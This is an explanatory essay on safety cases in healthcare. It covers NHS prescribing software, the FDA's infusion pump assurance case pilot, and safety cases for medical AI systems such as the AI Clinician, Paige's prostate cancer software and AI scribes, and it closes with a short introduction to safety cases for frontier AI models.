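| Addressed to | Recommendation in 2022 | Reply in 2022 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Advise ePMA manufacturers on their duties under device law | Promised to contact manufacturers and review their products' status | Had contacted them, but said many systems may not be medical devices |
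| NHS Digital and NHSX, both now part of NHS England | Promote safety cases and the role of safety officers | Accepted, with plans for more training | Some progress, but trusts needed further support |
| CQC | Review whether compliance with DCB0160 could form part of its regulation | Agreed to consider it by summer 2022 | Had abandoned its planned framework and was consulting on new ones |

The CQC also replied that the root cause was the design and licensing of the software, which it does not regulate. This is only partly convincing. The design did allow a dangerous default, but the problems also came from how the trust ran its services. It had chosen to use an adult system for children, had not set up a dose alert and had trained staff poorly.

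In 2026 HSSIB again asked the CQC to include compliance in its assessments and the MHRA to clarify when ePMA is a medical device. It asked NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care to set minimum safety requirements for ePMA, have outside experts assess compliance with the standards, and give trusts more support. HSSIB asked for this support because some trusts lack resources and expertise, a problem that Clare Crowley, a senior investigator, also stressed in HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026).

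Minimum requirements would save each hospital from writing its own list, and could make a limit on children's doses a condition of sale. Some of the people interviewed worried that these requirements would constrain products developed for a world market, or lead manufacturers to withdraw from England. Overall, HSSIB found support for a mandatory core to which hospitals could add. The joint medicines committee of children's doctors and pharmacists said in 2026 that for front-line prescribers and their patients "nothing has materially changed" since the report on Felicity's overdose.

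A change in the law may force a decision, because the legal notices behind the current standards lapse after July 2027. Their replacements could bring penalties for trusts and manufacturers that don't comply, but HSSIB could not find out how anyone would monitor compliance.

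## A regulator's trial: assurance cases for infusion pumps in the United States

In the United States, the medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reads the safety case for an infusion pump before the pump goes on sale. It began asking manufacturers for these documents in 2010. Safety cases for English hospital software mostly have no such outside reader, so the American experience gives some indication of what an outside reader adds.

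### Why the FDA started with pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs or liquid food into a patient's body at a controlled rate. American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million infusion pumps in 2006. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps from 2005 to 2009, including numerous injuries and deaths. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period. Fourteen of these recalls were Class I, the most serious kind, in which the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

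Users had made some of the mistakes, but the FDA traced many of the events to poor design and engineering, which can also cause user errors. Some screns did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who typed 154, the weight in pounds of a 70 kg patient, into a field meant for kilograms would more than double a weight-based dose. In another case, a software fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register one press of the zero key as two. The FDA had been dealing with such faults case by case, and the same ones kept recurring.

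Infusion pumps normally reach the market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) lists what the FDA examined for the most critical software, including a hazard analysis, engineering requirements, design documents, test results and a list of unresolved faults. Reviewers still had to work out which test was relevant to which hazard. Weinstock and Goodenough, of the Software Engineering Institute, expected assurance cases to let reviewers judge submissions more quickly and accurately.

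The comparison with an older pump also gives American manufacturers a partial answer to how safe is safe enough, which English hospitals lack. *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the FDA's justification to the White House budget office for collecting the documents, describes an assurance case as a systematic account of how a pump's differences from the older one affect safety. The weakness of this standard is that the older pump may have the same flaw, such as a bad keypad.

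### From draft to final guidance

On 23 April 2010, the FDA published its draft guidance and wrote to manufacturers about the design problems. It offered to have its experts check their software before they made a submission. It intended to turn the draft into a regulation, so that manufacturers would have to follow it or do something equivalent.

The FDA said manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful, according to *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* in the trade publication The Gray Sheet. In April 2011, Weinstock told an online audience that the FDA was finding too few "stepping stones" in the submissions, meaning too little reasoning between a claim and its evidence. He also said the criteria for evaluating an assurance case were still subjective, so a manufacturer could not easily tell how many steps would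 be enough.

Assurance cases took time to write, and in The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*, Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed pumps, acknowledged that they delayed submissions. The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* reports that industry speakers at an FDA workshop said stricter review might reduce recalls but could also keep safer designs off the market for longer.

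In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of a wider plan to strengthen the 510(k) system, with pumps as the first test. The pilot covered 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Meanwhile the industry began organising its own help. Slides from a 2011 symposium of INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, mention a template from the trade association AdvaMed and a working group at the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI).

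The FDA issued the final guidance on 2 December 2014, more than four and a half years after the draft. By then it had given up on making the guidance binding. In the final text, "should" means recommended, not required, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. According to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014), the FDA also appeared to relax its position on clinical studies and no longer expected one for every pump.

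Wassyng, Singh and colleagues fairly describe the FDA's request for an assurance case as a "(strong) recommendation", because a manufacturer that ignores the request still needs the FDA's clearance to sell the pump.

The FDA has kept the infusion pump guidance since the trial ended. It has added a note referring manufacturers to its June 2023 guidance on device software, but has not removed the recommendation to submit a safety case. In May 2026, its website still described the infusion pump guidance as one of the initiative's accomplishments.

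### One hazard, from claim to evidence

The FDA names four broad hazards that every pump's safety case should address: an error in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury. It also gives dozens of specific examples with possible causes, and expects manufacturers to add their own. For example, a pump may deliver fluid at the wrong rate because it doesn't follow its setting or because someone set it incorrectly.

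The table traces both through a safety case. The wording is illustrative, but the causes, arguments and evidence come from the FDA's guidance and the Software Engineering Institute's work on an imaginary pump.

| | The pump does not deliver the set rate | Someone sets the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pump keeps to the set rate within its stated accuracy | The risk from errors in entering the rate is under control |
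| Causes | Poor calibration; air pressure much lower inside the pump than outside | Pressing the wrong key; key bounce; using the wrong field or units |
| Argument | The stated accuracy is good enough for the drugs the pump will deliver, and the pump maintains it for a whole infusion | The keypad makes slips unlikely, the pump won't start if a value is missing, and it warns of a rate outside the limits in its drug library |
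| Evidence | Flow tests at the limits of the pump's range and with changes in temperature, pressure and thickness of fluid | Keypad design documents; tests of the keypad and its software; tests with users; error logs |

A manufacturer needs both columns because a pump can pass every flow test in the first and still deliver fluid at the wrong rate. Suppose a nurse enters 10 ml an hour and key bounce turns it into 100. An accurate pump will then deliver 100 ml an hour, and a bag meant to last ten hours will be empty in one.

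The wording of the claim also matters. Weinstock and Goodenough advise against claiming that a pump always delivers the prescribed amount, because a pump can't clear a blocked line or detect that a nurse has entered a rate nobody prescribed. It is more honest to claim that the risk of a wrong dose is under control. The manufacturer can then explain how the pump responds when something goes wrong, for example by sounding an alarm.

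Some of the evidence in their example is weaker than it looks. Their evidence that programming errors are rare is a hospital log that the chief nurse reviews every month. But the log misses errors that nobody notices, and a new pump has no log yet. They also give the acceptable error rate only as the letter E, although choosing that number is one of the hardest parts of the argument. The FDA now asks manufacturers to justify such limits.

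Another part of their argument relies on a second nurse checking the settings in places such as intensive care. A manufacturer can recommend this but can't make a hospital do it, and seven checks failed to prevent the overdose on the English children's ward.

Tests with users have limits too. A near-final version of the guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends at least 15 people from each group of intended users. If a confusing screen causes one nurse in 20 to make a mistake, there is about a 46% chance that none of the 15 nurses tested will make it. Weinstock and Goodenough also draw on earlier FDA advice about bias in these tests. Volunteers may be more capable or more recently trained than ordinary users, and test staff may help them without meaning to. The safety case should explain why none of these problems distorted the results.

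### What reviewers and manufacturers learned

The final guidance includes advice based on the safety cases that FDA staff had reviewed. Manufacturers should provide a separate argument that their list of hazards is complete, and should show that every hazardous situation has at least one control that they have tested in the final design. Those who use their own format should add a summary to help the reviewer find information. The FDA also reports that manufacturers benefited from discussing their safety cases with the agency early.

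FDA reviewers compare the arguments with reports about pumps already in use, which is probably the most valuable part of the review. If a manufacturer claims that key bounce is negligible, the agency can check that claim against thousands of incident reports. The same kind of comparison would have exposed the false leak rate in the Nimrod safety case.

*The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) concentrated on the passages about proof. For example, a manufacturer that finds a type of programming error in one part of its software should provide evidence that it has looked for the same type of error everywhere else, and marking the error "fixed" in a hazard log would not be enough.

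The industry's main guide is AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), known as TIR38. It explains how to write the report the FDA wants and includes a detailed but "strictly hypothetical" example. Manufacturers have little else to learn from, because the FDA generally cannot disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information in a submission. Weinstock and Goodenough used an imaginary pump for a similar reason. NHS teams also complained about the lack of real examples, although hospitals have less reason to keep theirs secret.

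Templates could make assurance cases easier to write and review, but they could also turn the review back into a checklist exercise. Weinstock suggested that once the FDA had accepted a standard argument for keypads, a manufacturer could state that the argument applied and supply the listed evidence. The FDA could then review the device "without ever looking at the argument". This would save time on an ordinary keypad, but somebody would still need to notice when the standard argument doesn't fit, as with a touchscreen that behaves differently when a nurse wears gloves.

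### How much work is it?

American agencies must estimate how long their paperwork takes to complete, and the industry disputed the FDA's estimates for safety cases. The agency expected 31 pump submissions a year, the average for the previous five years. It allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards listed in its draft guidance, or 56 hours per safety case.

One commenter objected that manufacturers would have to reconsider each hazard at several stages of development. The FDA agreed that an hour was too little and doubled the estimate to 112 hours. It then received two more comments, which it describes in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014).

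| Source | Estimate for one safety case |
|---|---|
| FDA, first estimate | 56 hours |
| FDA, revised estimate | 112 hours |
| Commenter, for an experienced team | 560 hours |
| Informal survey of manufacturers, average | 12.83 months of one person's work |
| Informal survey of manufacturers, highest answer | 36 months of one person's work |

At 160 hours a month, the survey average comes to about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's figure. The FDA kept its estimate at 112 hours. It said the survey did not explain its method or how many hours it counted as a month. It also said the 560 hours included work that the law already required, such as gathering data from across the product's development.

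Both sides could be right, because the FDA was estimating the effort of writing an argument about an analysis the manufacturer had already done, while the manufacturers were probably including much of the analysis. The FDA said that in its experience, most of the effort went into finding the hazards and controlling them properly. If manufacturers had done this work properly before 2010, they should have had fewer recalls for design faults. Some of the extra months may therefore have been the most useful part of the exercise, though nobody has shown how many.

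The FDA valued the work at $65 an hour, or $7,280 per submission. At the same rate, the experienced team's 560 hours would cost $36,400. The agency was not very careful with its figures, since the same document uses 31 submissions a year in one place and 46 in another. The FDA expected no extra cost to itself and did not plan to add reviewers or lengthen reviews.

In March 2017 the FDA proposed to renew the estimate, but that August it withdrew the proposal in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017), having concluded that its general estimate for 510(k) submissions already included the work. The FDA stopped counting the hours separately but did not change what it asked manufacturers to send.

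### Did the safety cases change decisions?

The FDA reports the results of its pilot in one sentence on its web page about the programme, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. With safety cases, the FDA cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, and the FDA's review time did not change significantly.

This is some of the most direct evidence in healthcare that safety cases affect a regulator's decisions, but it is very thin. The FDA gives no figures for any of these results and does not say which earlier submissions it used for comparison. With only 30 submissions, a modest difference could easily be due to chance. For instance, if the FDA normally cleared 70% of pumps, it would still clear at least 24 out of 30 (80%) about one time in six.

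The pilot may also have attracted better submissions. Chapman had said that the new documents were slowing manufacturers down. If the least prepared companies waited to submit, the FDA would have cleared a larger share of the submissions it received, even with no benefit from the safety cases.

More clearances would be good for patients if manufacturers had found and fixed faults while writing the safety case, but not if they had only become better at describing the same pumps. The longer replies could similarly mean that engineers were redesigning something or only revising a diagram. The FDA's summary gives no example of a pump that a manufacturer changed because of its safety case. The unchanged review time is a little disappointing for those who expected faster reviews, but reviewers may have used the same hours to ask better questions.

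The FDA reports clearer changes from its inspections. Starting in November 2011, it inspected all 20 registered companies then making infusion pumps, and returned to those with serious problems until they had corrected them. It says that its findings improved overall and that companies kept making corrections "as a result of the FDA inspections". Inspectors can see what happens in a factory, which document reviewers cannot. The FDA can also combine inspection with document review, since it may inspect a manufacturer before clearing a new pump.

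### Why incident counts can't settle the question

The guidance was meant to reduce recalls and adverse events, but even a large fall in their numbers after 2014 would not show that safety cases had caused it. During the same few years the FDA also inspected every manufacturer, offered to check their software, held a public workshop and launched a website to teach hospitals about the risks of pumps, and any of these could have prevented harm.

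A lack of improvement would be just as hard to interpret. The FDA asks for a safety case only when a manufacturer submits a new or changed pump, and hospitals keep using the old ones. Suppose hospitals replace a tenth of their pumps each year and the new ones cause half as many incidents. After three years, incidents would have fallen by only 15%. If the FDA's publicity had meanwhile led staff to report a 20% larger share of the incidents they saw, reports would have risen by 2%.

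Recall counts have a similar problem. A manufacturer that examines its pumps more carefully may find more faults and recall more of them, which is good for patients but makes its recall record look worse. A single recall can also cover anything from a few hundred pumps to a whole product line.

A fairer study would compare pumps cleared with and without a safety case, preferably from the same manufacturers, and count incidents per hour of use. It would still have to account for general improvements in technology.

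Looking directly for changed decisions would be cheaper. The FDA has the questions its reviewers asked about each safety case and the manufacturers' replies. Someone with access could count how often a question led to a change in the pump and how often it led only to a change in the document. But when the FDA asked in 2014 for permission to collect safety cases, it said it did not intend to tabulate or publish the results.

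The pump trial has influenced other devices less than the 2011 plan suggested it might, at least through this guidance, which still applies only to infusion pumps and their accessories. Fransson, Andersson and colleagues (2024) took the method further by evaluating a way of writing assurance cases for the cybersecurity of medical devices. Standards and regulations already require manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and describe their controls, so, as with pumps, manufacturers would be adding an argument to work they already have to do.

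## Published safety cases for medical AI

The maker of an infusion pump can trace a fault such as key bounce to particular lines of code and show that its engineers have corrected them. The developers of a machine-learning model collect examples, such as biopsy images with doctors' diagnoses, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers match them, so nobody writes equivalent lines of code. A safety case for such a model therefore has to justify the examples as well as the software.

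### What changes when software learns from data

Programmers normally work from a written specification, and testers check the product against it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that in machine learning, representative data largely replace the detailed specification. If the data are misleading, a model can match them perfectly and still be dangerous.

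*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives two well-known examples of models that relied on misleading patterns. One model for detecting pneumonia used hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. Another learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications, which was true in its data because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used this model to decide who needed less care could have withdrawn the treatment that protected patients with asthma.

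A model may also work well in one hospital and badly in another. Many hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. In an independent test reported in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the model caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Averages can hide failures in small groups of patients. If a model finds 98% of common cancers but misses every case of a rare type that makes up 1% of the total, it will still find 97% of all cancers. That looks excellent unless the results are separated by type. NHS England's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns manufacturers about rare conditions for this reason. It also warns them not to assume that a hospital's past records are free of bias.

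Evidence about a model can also become outdated. Paterson and colleagues describe developers who move a model to a smaller computer and have to store its numbers less precisely. The model may then perform worse, so they need to repeat their tests. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes an appendix on updates to the AI software or the scanner. A hospital might therefore weaken the manufacturer's evidence just by changing its scanner.

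### AMLAS, a method for arguing about a model

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published guidance on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method they developed for such arguments. The method has six stages, each with a template argument that developers fill in as they work. The example below is invented.

| Stage | What the developers must show | Example: a model that looks for cancer in biopsy images |
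|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | How the model could contribute to a hazard in its setting | The model misses a cancer, and the pathologist misses it too |
| 2. Requirements | What the model must do to keep that hazard under control | Find at least 98% of cancers, including small ones, on images from either of two scanners |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images from both scanners, with enough examples of rare cancers |
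| 4. Training | The choices made in training suit the requirements | Reasons for accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data it has not seen | Separate results for each scanner and type of cancer |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the real system | Tests on the hospital's computers, then monitoring in use |

Developers can go back to earlier stages. For example, if the tests in stage 5 show that the model misses small cancers on one scanner, the developers may need to tighten the requirement and collect more images from that scanner.

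The method's main strength is that it links each test to something that could hurt a patient. NHS England's February 2023 supplement adds that clinicians should help set the requirements and judge the data. Manufacturers and hospitals should also agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to define precise safety measures for a model, justify the data from a safety perspective, or best check that the evidence remains valid in use. They designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples rather than for generative AI, such as large language models.

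Most published safety cases for medical AI come from people who built the system, the method or both. Their reports can show that an expert team constructed an argument and which hazards the team found. But they are poor evidence of what an ordinary hospital would achieve, and teams whose attempts failed are less likely to publish. Paterson and colleagues themselves welcome independent tests, such as Borg and colleagues' test on automatic braking for cars.

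### The AI Clinician: hazards that led to retraining

One of the first medical uses of AMLAS was on the AI Clinician, a research system published in 2018 that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Patients with sepsis often need fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but doctors disagree about the right doses. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward by analysing past decisions and their outcomes. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission.

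*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which reports a later experiment with the same system, describes how the developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 possible states. Every block had a suggested dose of each treatment.

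Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* whether the system's advice was safe. Their team included the system's developers and two of the York researchers behind AMLAS. They chose four dangerous decisions and counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 data points from the records.

| Dangerous decision | Data points where it was possible | How often doctors did it |
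|---|---|---|
| Giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum dose of vasopressors when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who probably has too much already | 9,409 | 37% |

The claim was, in effect, that the AI would recommend these four dangerous decisions less often than doctors made them. The original version did so for three of them, but showed no clear difference from doctors on the other, which is third in the table. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, which they set by trial and error.

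| Who decided | Dangerous decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original AI | 20,079 | about 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

Here a hazard analysis clearly changed a model, but only modestly, since the retrained AI still recommended about 94% as many dangerous decisions as the original. All four dangerous decisions depend on doses and measurements that a computer can read, so a simple rule outside the model could have caught every one. The rule would probably have to warn the doctor rather than block the dose, because some patients need unusual treatment. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

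The comparison with doctors is also weaker evidence for the AI than it looks. Doctors left patients with low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, probably with good reason in some cases. These patients tended to be less ill than others, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records included some people at the end of life. The AI's lower count may therefore come partly from recommending treatment for patients whom doctors were right not to treat.

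Festor and colleagues estimated the new model's value from the old records, without treating any patients on its advice. It scored 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and about 0 for the doctors. The new score includes the penalties, so the two AI scores are not directly comparable. The team did not carry out the deployment stage of AMLAS, and described the system as a proof of concept that hospitals should not use as it stood. The safety work changed the model, but it could not affect deployment or monitoring because neither took place.

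In the same year, another team published a safety case for an artificial pancreas, a system with even less human supervision. A sensor measures the glucose level of a person with diabetes, and software uses the readings to control an insulin pump. If a learned model predicts too high a glucose level, the pump may deliver too much insulin before anyone notices. The safety case focused on how far to trust these predictions, given how much patients' bodies differ. The team implemented a deep-learning model to analyse the argument in detail, but used the artificial pancreas to represent a wider class of devices. The paper is better evidence that such a safety case can be written than that writing one would change a product.

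### Prostate cancer: a safety case for one hospital

A more recent safety case covers software that NHS pathologists used for real patients. The software, made by the New York company Paige, looks for prostate cancer in scanned slides of biopsy tissue. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses how one hospital used it during Articulate Pro, a study at three NHS sites.

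The software classifies each slide as suspicious or not. If a slide is suspicious, the software marks the spot most likely to contain cancer and produces a "tissue map" that fades out the areas classified as harmless. A second module then grades the cancer using the Gleason score, which normally runs from 6 to 10, with higher scores for more aggressive disease. The pathologist has to click a button to see any of this, and makes the final diagnosis.

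Regulators had already approved the software for some uses. The FDA had approved the detection module only as a check after the pathologist had made a diagnosis, while its British and European markings also allowed pathologists to use it as they worked. The grading module had the British and European markings but no FDA approval. Jia and colleagues argue that approval is not enough because, as with prescribing software, much depends on how each hospital sets up the product.

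The safety case's top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the software in that hospital. This is close to Haddon-Cave's advice after the Nimrod inquiry to claim that risks are under control rather than that a system is safe. A team of clinicians, engineers and AI specialists went through each step of the work and identified eight hazards.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
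|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It reports cancer on a healthy slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It finds cancer but marks a harmless spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| The tissue map shows only part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The map shows the cancer and some healthy tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| The map shows only healthy tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
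| The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| The result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

Some of these hazards occurred. One patient's slide contained a 0.6 mm area of cancer, but the software marked a harmless spot elsewhere. The tissue map did show the cancer, along with some healthy tissue.

The analysis also identified a risk created by the hospital's own privacy rules. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige's software, so a result could be matched to the wrong patient. The control was a unique link from each patient's record to the right result. A manufacturer could hardly have listed this hazard in detail, because the other two hospitals connected the software differently.

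The ratings are less convincing. Jia and colleagues accept that a wrong Gleason score could have severe consequences, including too much or too little treatment. But they rated the severity as only moderate, partly because doctors also consider blood tests and other findings. A rating one level higher would have made the risk "major", and their rules require action on every major risk, so one debatable score determined whether the hospital had to do more, as with penicillamine.

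The "negligible" rating for marking the wrong spot is also hard to defend. In an earlier study, before Paige added the tissue map, a pathologist correctly identified cancer on a slide. The software agreed but marked a harmless spot, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues justified the rating on the grounds that pathologists in the hospital had still found the cancer when the software marked the wrong spot. The map may well make the mistake less likely, but it would not make a missed cancer less serious.

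The largest gap is the missing evidence for the lowest-level claims. Jia and colleagues marked all five "to be developed" and left the hospital's safety team and the wider study to supply the evidence. For instance, they claim that testing, training and instructions control the risk of missed cancers, but they attach no test results. They also had no figures for how often the hazards occurred, and did not study how far pathologists might come to rely on the software.

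The safety case changed the hazard log more than the product. The team added one control and replaced a general hazard in the manufacturer's log with four more precise ones, but the model remained the same at all three hospitals. Jia and colleagues credit the hospital's IT specialists with creating the link to patients' records, so the link might have existed without the safety case. They concluded that the remaining risks were acceptable and needed no further controls. They recommended recording each disagreement between the software and the pathologist and then holding regular audits, but left the design of such a monitoring system to future work.

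Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige, and Clare Verrill led the study of its software. They had the access needed to describe the system accurately, but also reasons to want it to go ahead.

### What the hospital study added

A year later, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) presented results from all three hospitals. Pathologists used the software in 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases. The study supplied some of the numbers missing from the safety case.

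In one phase, pathologists at two hospitals recorded diagnoses for 386 patients before looking at the software's answers. The diagnosis or grade then changed for 21 patients (5.4%), and the change could have affected treatment for five. One patient's diagnosis changed from benign to a low-grade cancer that doctors would monitor.

Some of the benefit probably came from having another person look at the slide rather than from the software itself, because disagreements with the software often led to a second opinion from another pathologist. Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the grade, and in ten of those the final grade matched neither the first pathologist's nor the software's.

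The software missed few cancers. In this phase it cleared 11 cases that it should have flagged, but nine of them contained suspicious cells that were not diagnosable as cancer, which leaves two missed cancers out of about 290. In the final phase, when pathologists could consult the software at any time, all six of its misses were of the less serious kind. But the study used the pathologist's decision as the correct answer in that phase, and the pathologist may have seen the software's result before deciding. If the software missed a cancer and the pathologist trusted it, the study would have counted the case as correct.

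The study also showed that the recommended monitoring could be hard to carry out. The third hospital stopped recording separate diagnoses after 11 cases because the data entry and second opinions took too long. A hospital without research funding might struggle to log every disagreement for years.

In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), Verrill said that the study provided vital evidence that the NHS could introduce such technology safely and effectively. The study supports wider use in hospitals that set up the technology with similar care, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals with different scanners, less IT support or pathologists who have grown used to agreeing with the software.

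### Do explanations count as evidence?

Jia and colleagues treat the marked spot and the tissue map as a form of explanation because they show where the software predicts the cancer is. They count both as ways to control risk, which raises the wider question of whether a model's explanations belong in a safety case.

Explanations can help developers find faults. If one shows that a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's marks in the corner of an X-ray, the developers know that a high test score is misleading. NHS England's supplement lets manufacturers include explainability among the safety requirements, but recommends deciding case by case whether to do so because people define the term differently.

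Two papers give reasons to doubt that explanations prove much. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) argues that a model can meet other goals, such as reliability, without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanations had yet to be proven in practice. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) is more favourable to explainability in general, but warns that methods for explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards can be inaccurate and misleading, because they only approximate what the model did.

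Paige's software illustrates both views. One of its explanations, a marked spot, led a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis, while another, a tissue map, later showed a cancer that the spot had missed. A sensible safety case would therefore test an explanation like any other control. Pathologists could read the same slides with and without the map, including slides on which the software is wrong, to see whether the map helps them notice the software's errors. If it doesn't, the map may still be useful for research or training, but it is not evidence that patients are safer.

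### AI scribes: using the tools before writing the safety case

AI scribes, the AI that has spread fastest through NHS consulting rooms, have much less published safety analysis. These tools, also called ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and use generative AI to write the notes and letters. NHS England published guidance on adopting them on 27 April 2025. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), organisations had to assign a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and complete the DCB0160 documents, which include a safety case.

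Six weeks later, on 9 June, NHS England warned in a letter that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many suppliers had not met basic NHS standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. NHS England told organisations not to use these scribes. It also said that the trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using one, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

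Some clinicians may not have realised they were breaking rules. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write that the letter revealed how many were unaware of their legal obligations. Both have commercial interests in clinical safety work, but the low compliance in Oskrochi's survey of NHS organisations makes their claim easy to believe.

The letter is an unusual case of missing safety paperwork leading to a national instruction to stop using a technology, though security and data protection were also among the reasons. NHS England was reacting to the absence of the required checks, not to anything learned about scribes from a safety case. There appears to be no public count of the organisations that stopped using scribes.

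In January 2026 NHS England opened a national registry of suppliers. Being listed provides limited assurance because, as Hassey and Gooch note in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (2026), suppliers certify their own compliance with the clinical safety standards. They also report that in the evaluation NHS England used to support the technology, which covered more than 17,000 patient encounters, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These are real benefits, but they don't show how often the notes were wrong.

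In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, drew attention to errors that AI scribes had made in NHS records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Healthwatch collected examples but did not measure how often such errors occur.

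A safety case for a scribe would probably list the clinician's review of each note as its main control. This control is weak if the notes are fluent and the clinician is busy, and patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. If a scribe reversed an important meaning in one note in 1,000, a practice with five GPs who each see 25 patients a day would produce such a note about every eight working days. The practice could test the control by having actors perform scripted consultations and counting the errors that remain after the GP approves the notes.

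It also became less clear who would check the products before doctors used them. In 2025 NHS England had said that any scribe that summarises consultations must be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. The medical device regulator, the MHRA, published new guidance on the status of scribes on 29 July 2026, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). A month later, Stanciuc reported that 27 scribes were in use in England and that the MHRA had not classified them as medical devices. The NHS safety standards still apply to these tools, but no regulator routinely enforces them, so Stanciuc's claim that there is no England-wide oversight is slightly overstated.

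Hospitals and GP practices therefore have to do much of the safety work themselves, with few examples to follow. AMLAS was not designed for generative AI. In April 2026, *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (NHS England, 2026) still listed example hazard logs and safety cases among the materials NHS England planned to publish during 2026 and 2027.

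## Applying the lessons to general-purpose AI models

An AI scribe has one job, so a GP practice can at least list the ways a wrong note might hurt a patient. That is much harder with general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, because the same model may draft a clinic letter and repair a bank's software, and people keep finding new uses for it. Even so, researchers have proposed safety cases since 2024 for the most capable of these models, often called "frontier" models. These researchers are mainly concerned with disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than the individual errors that worry hospitals.

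### Who proposes them, and why

Two papers from 2024 did most to establish the idea of safety cases for AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues proposed that a developer write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and that an independent third party review it. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, which they defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

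Some of the proposed arguments estimate the risk directly. Others are "inability arguments", in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If that is true, nobody needs to know whether the model would try to do it.

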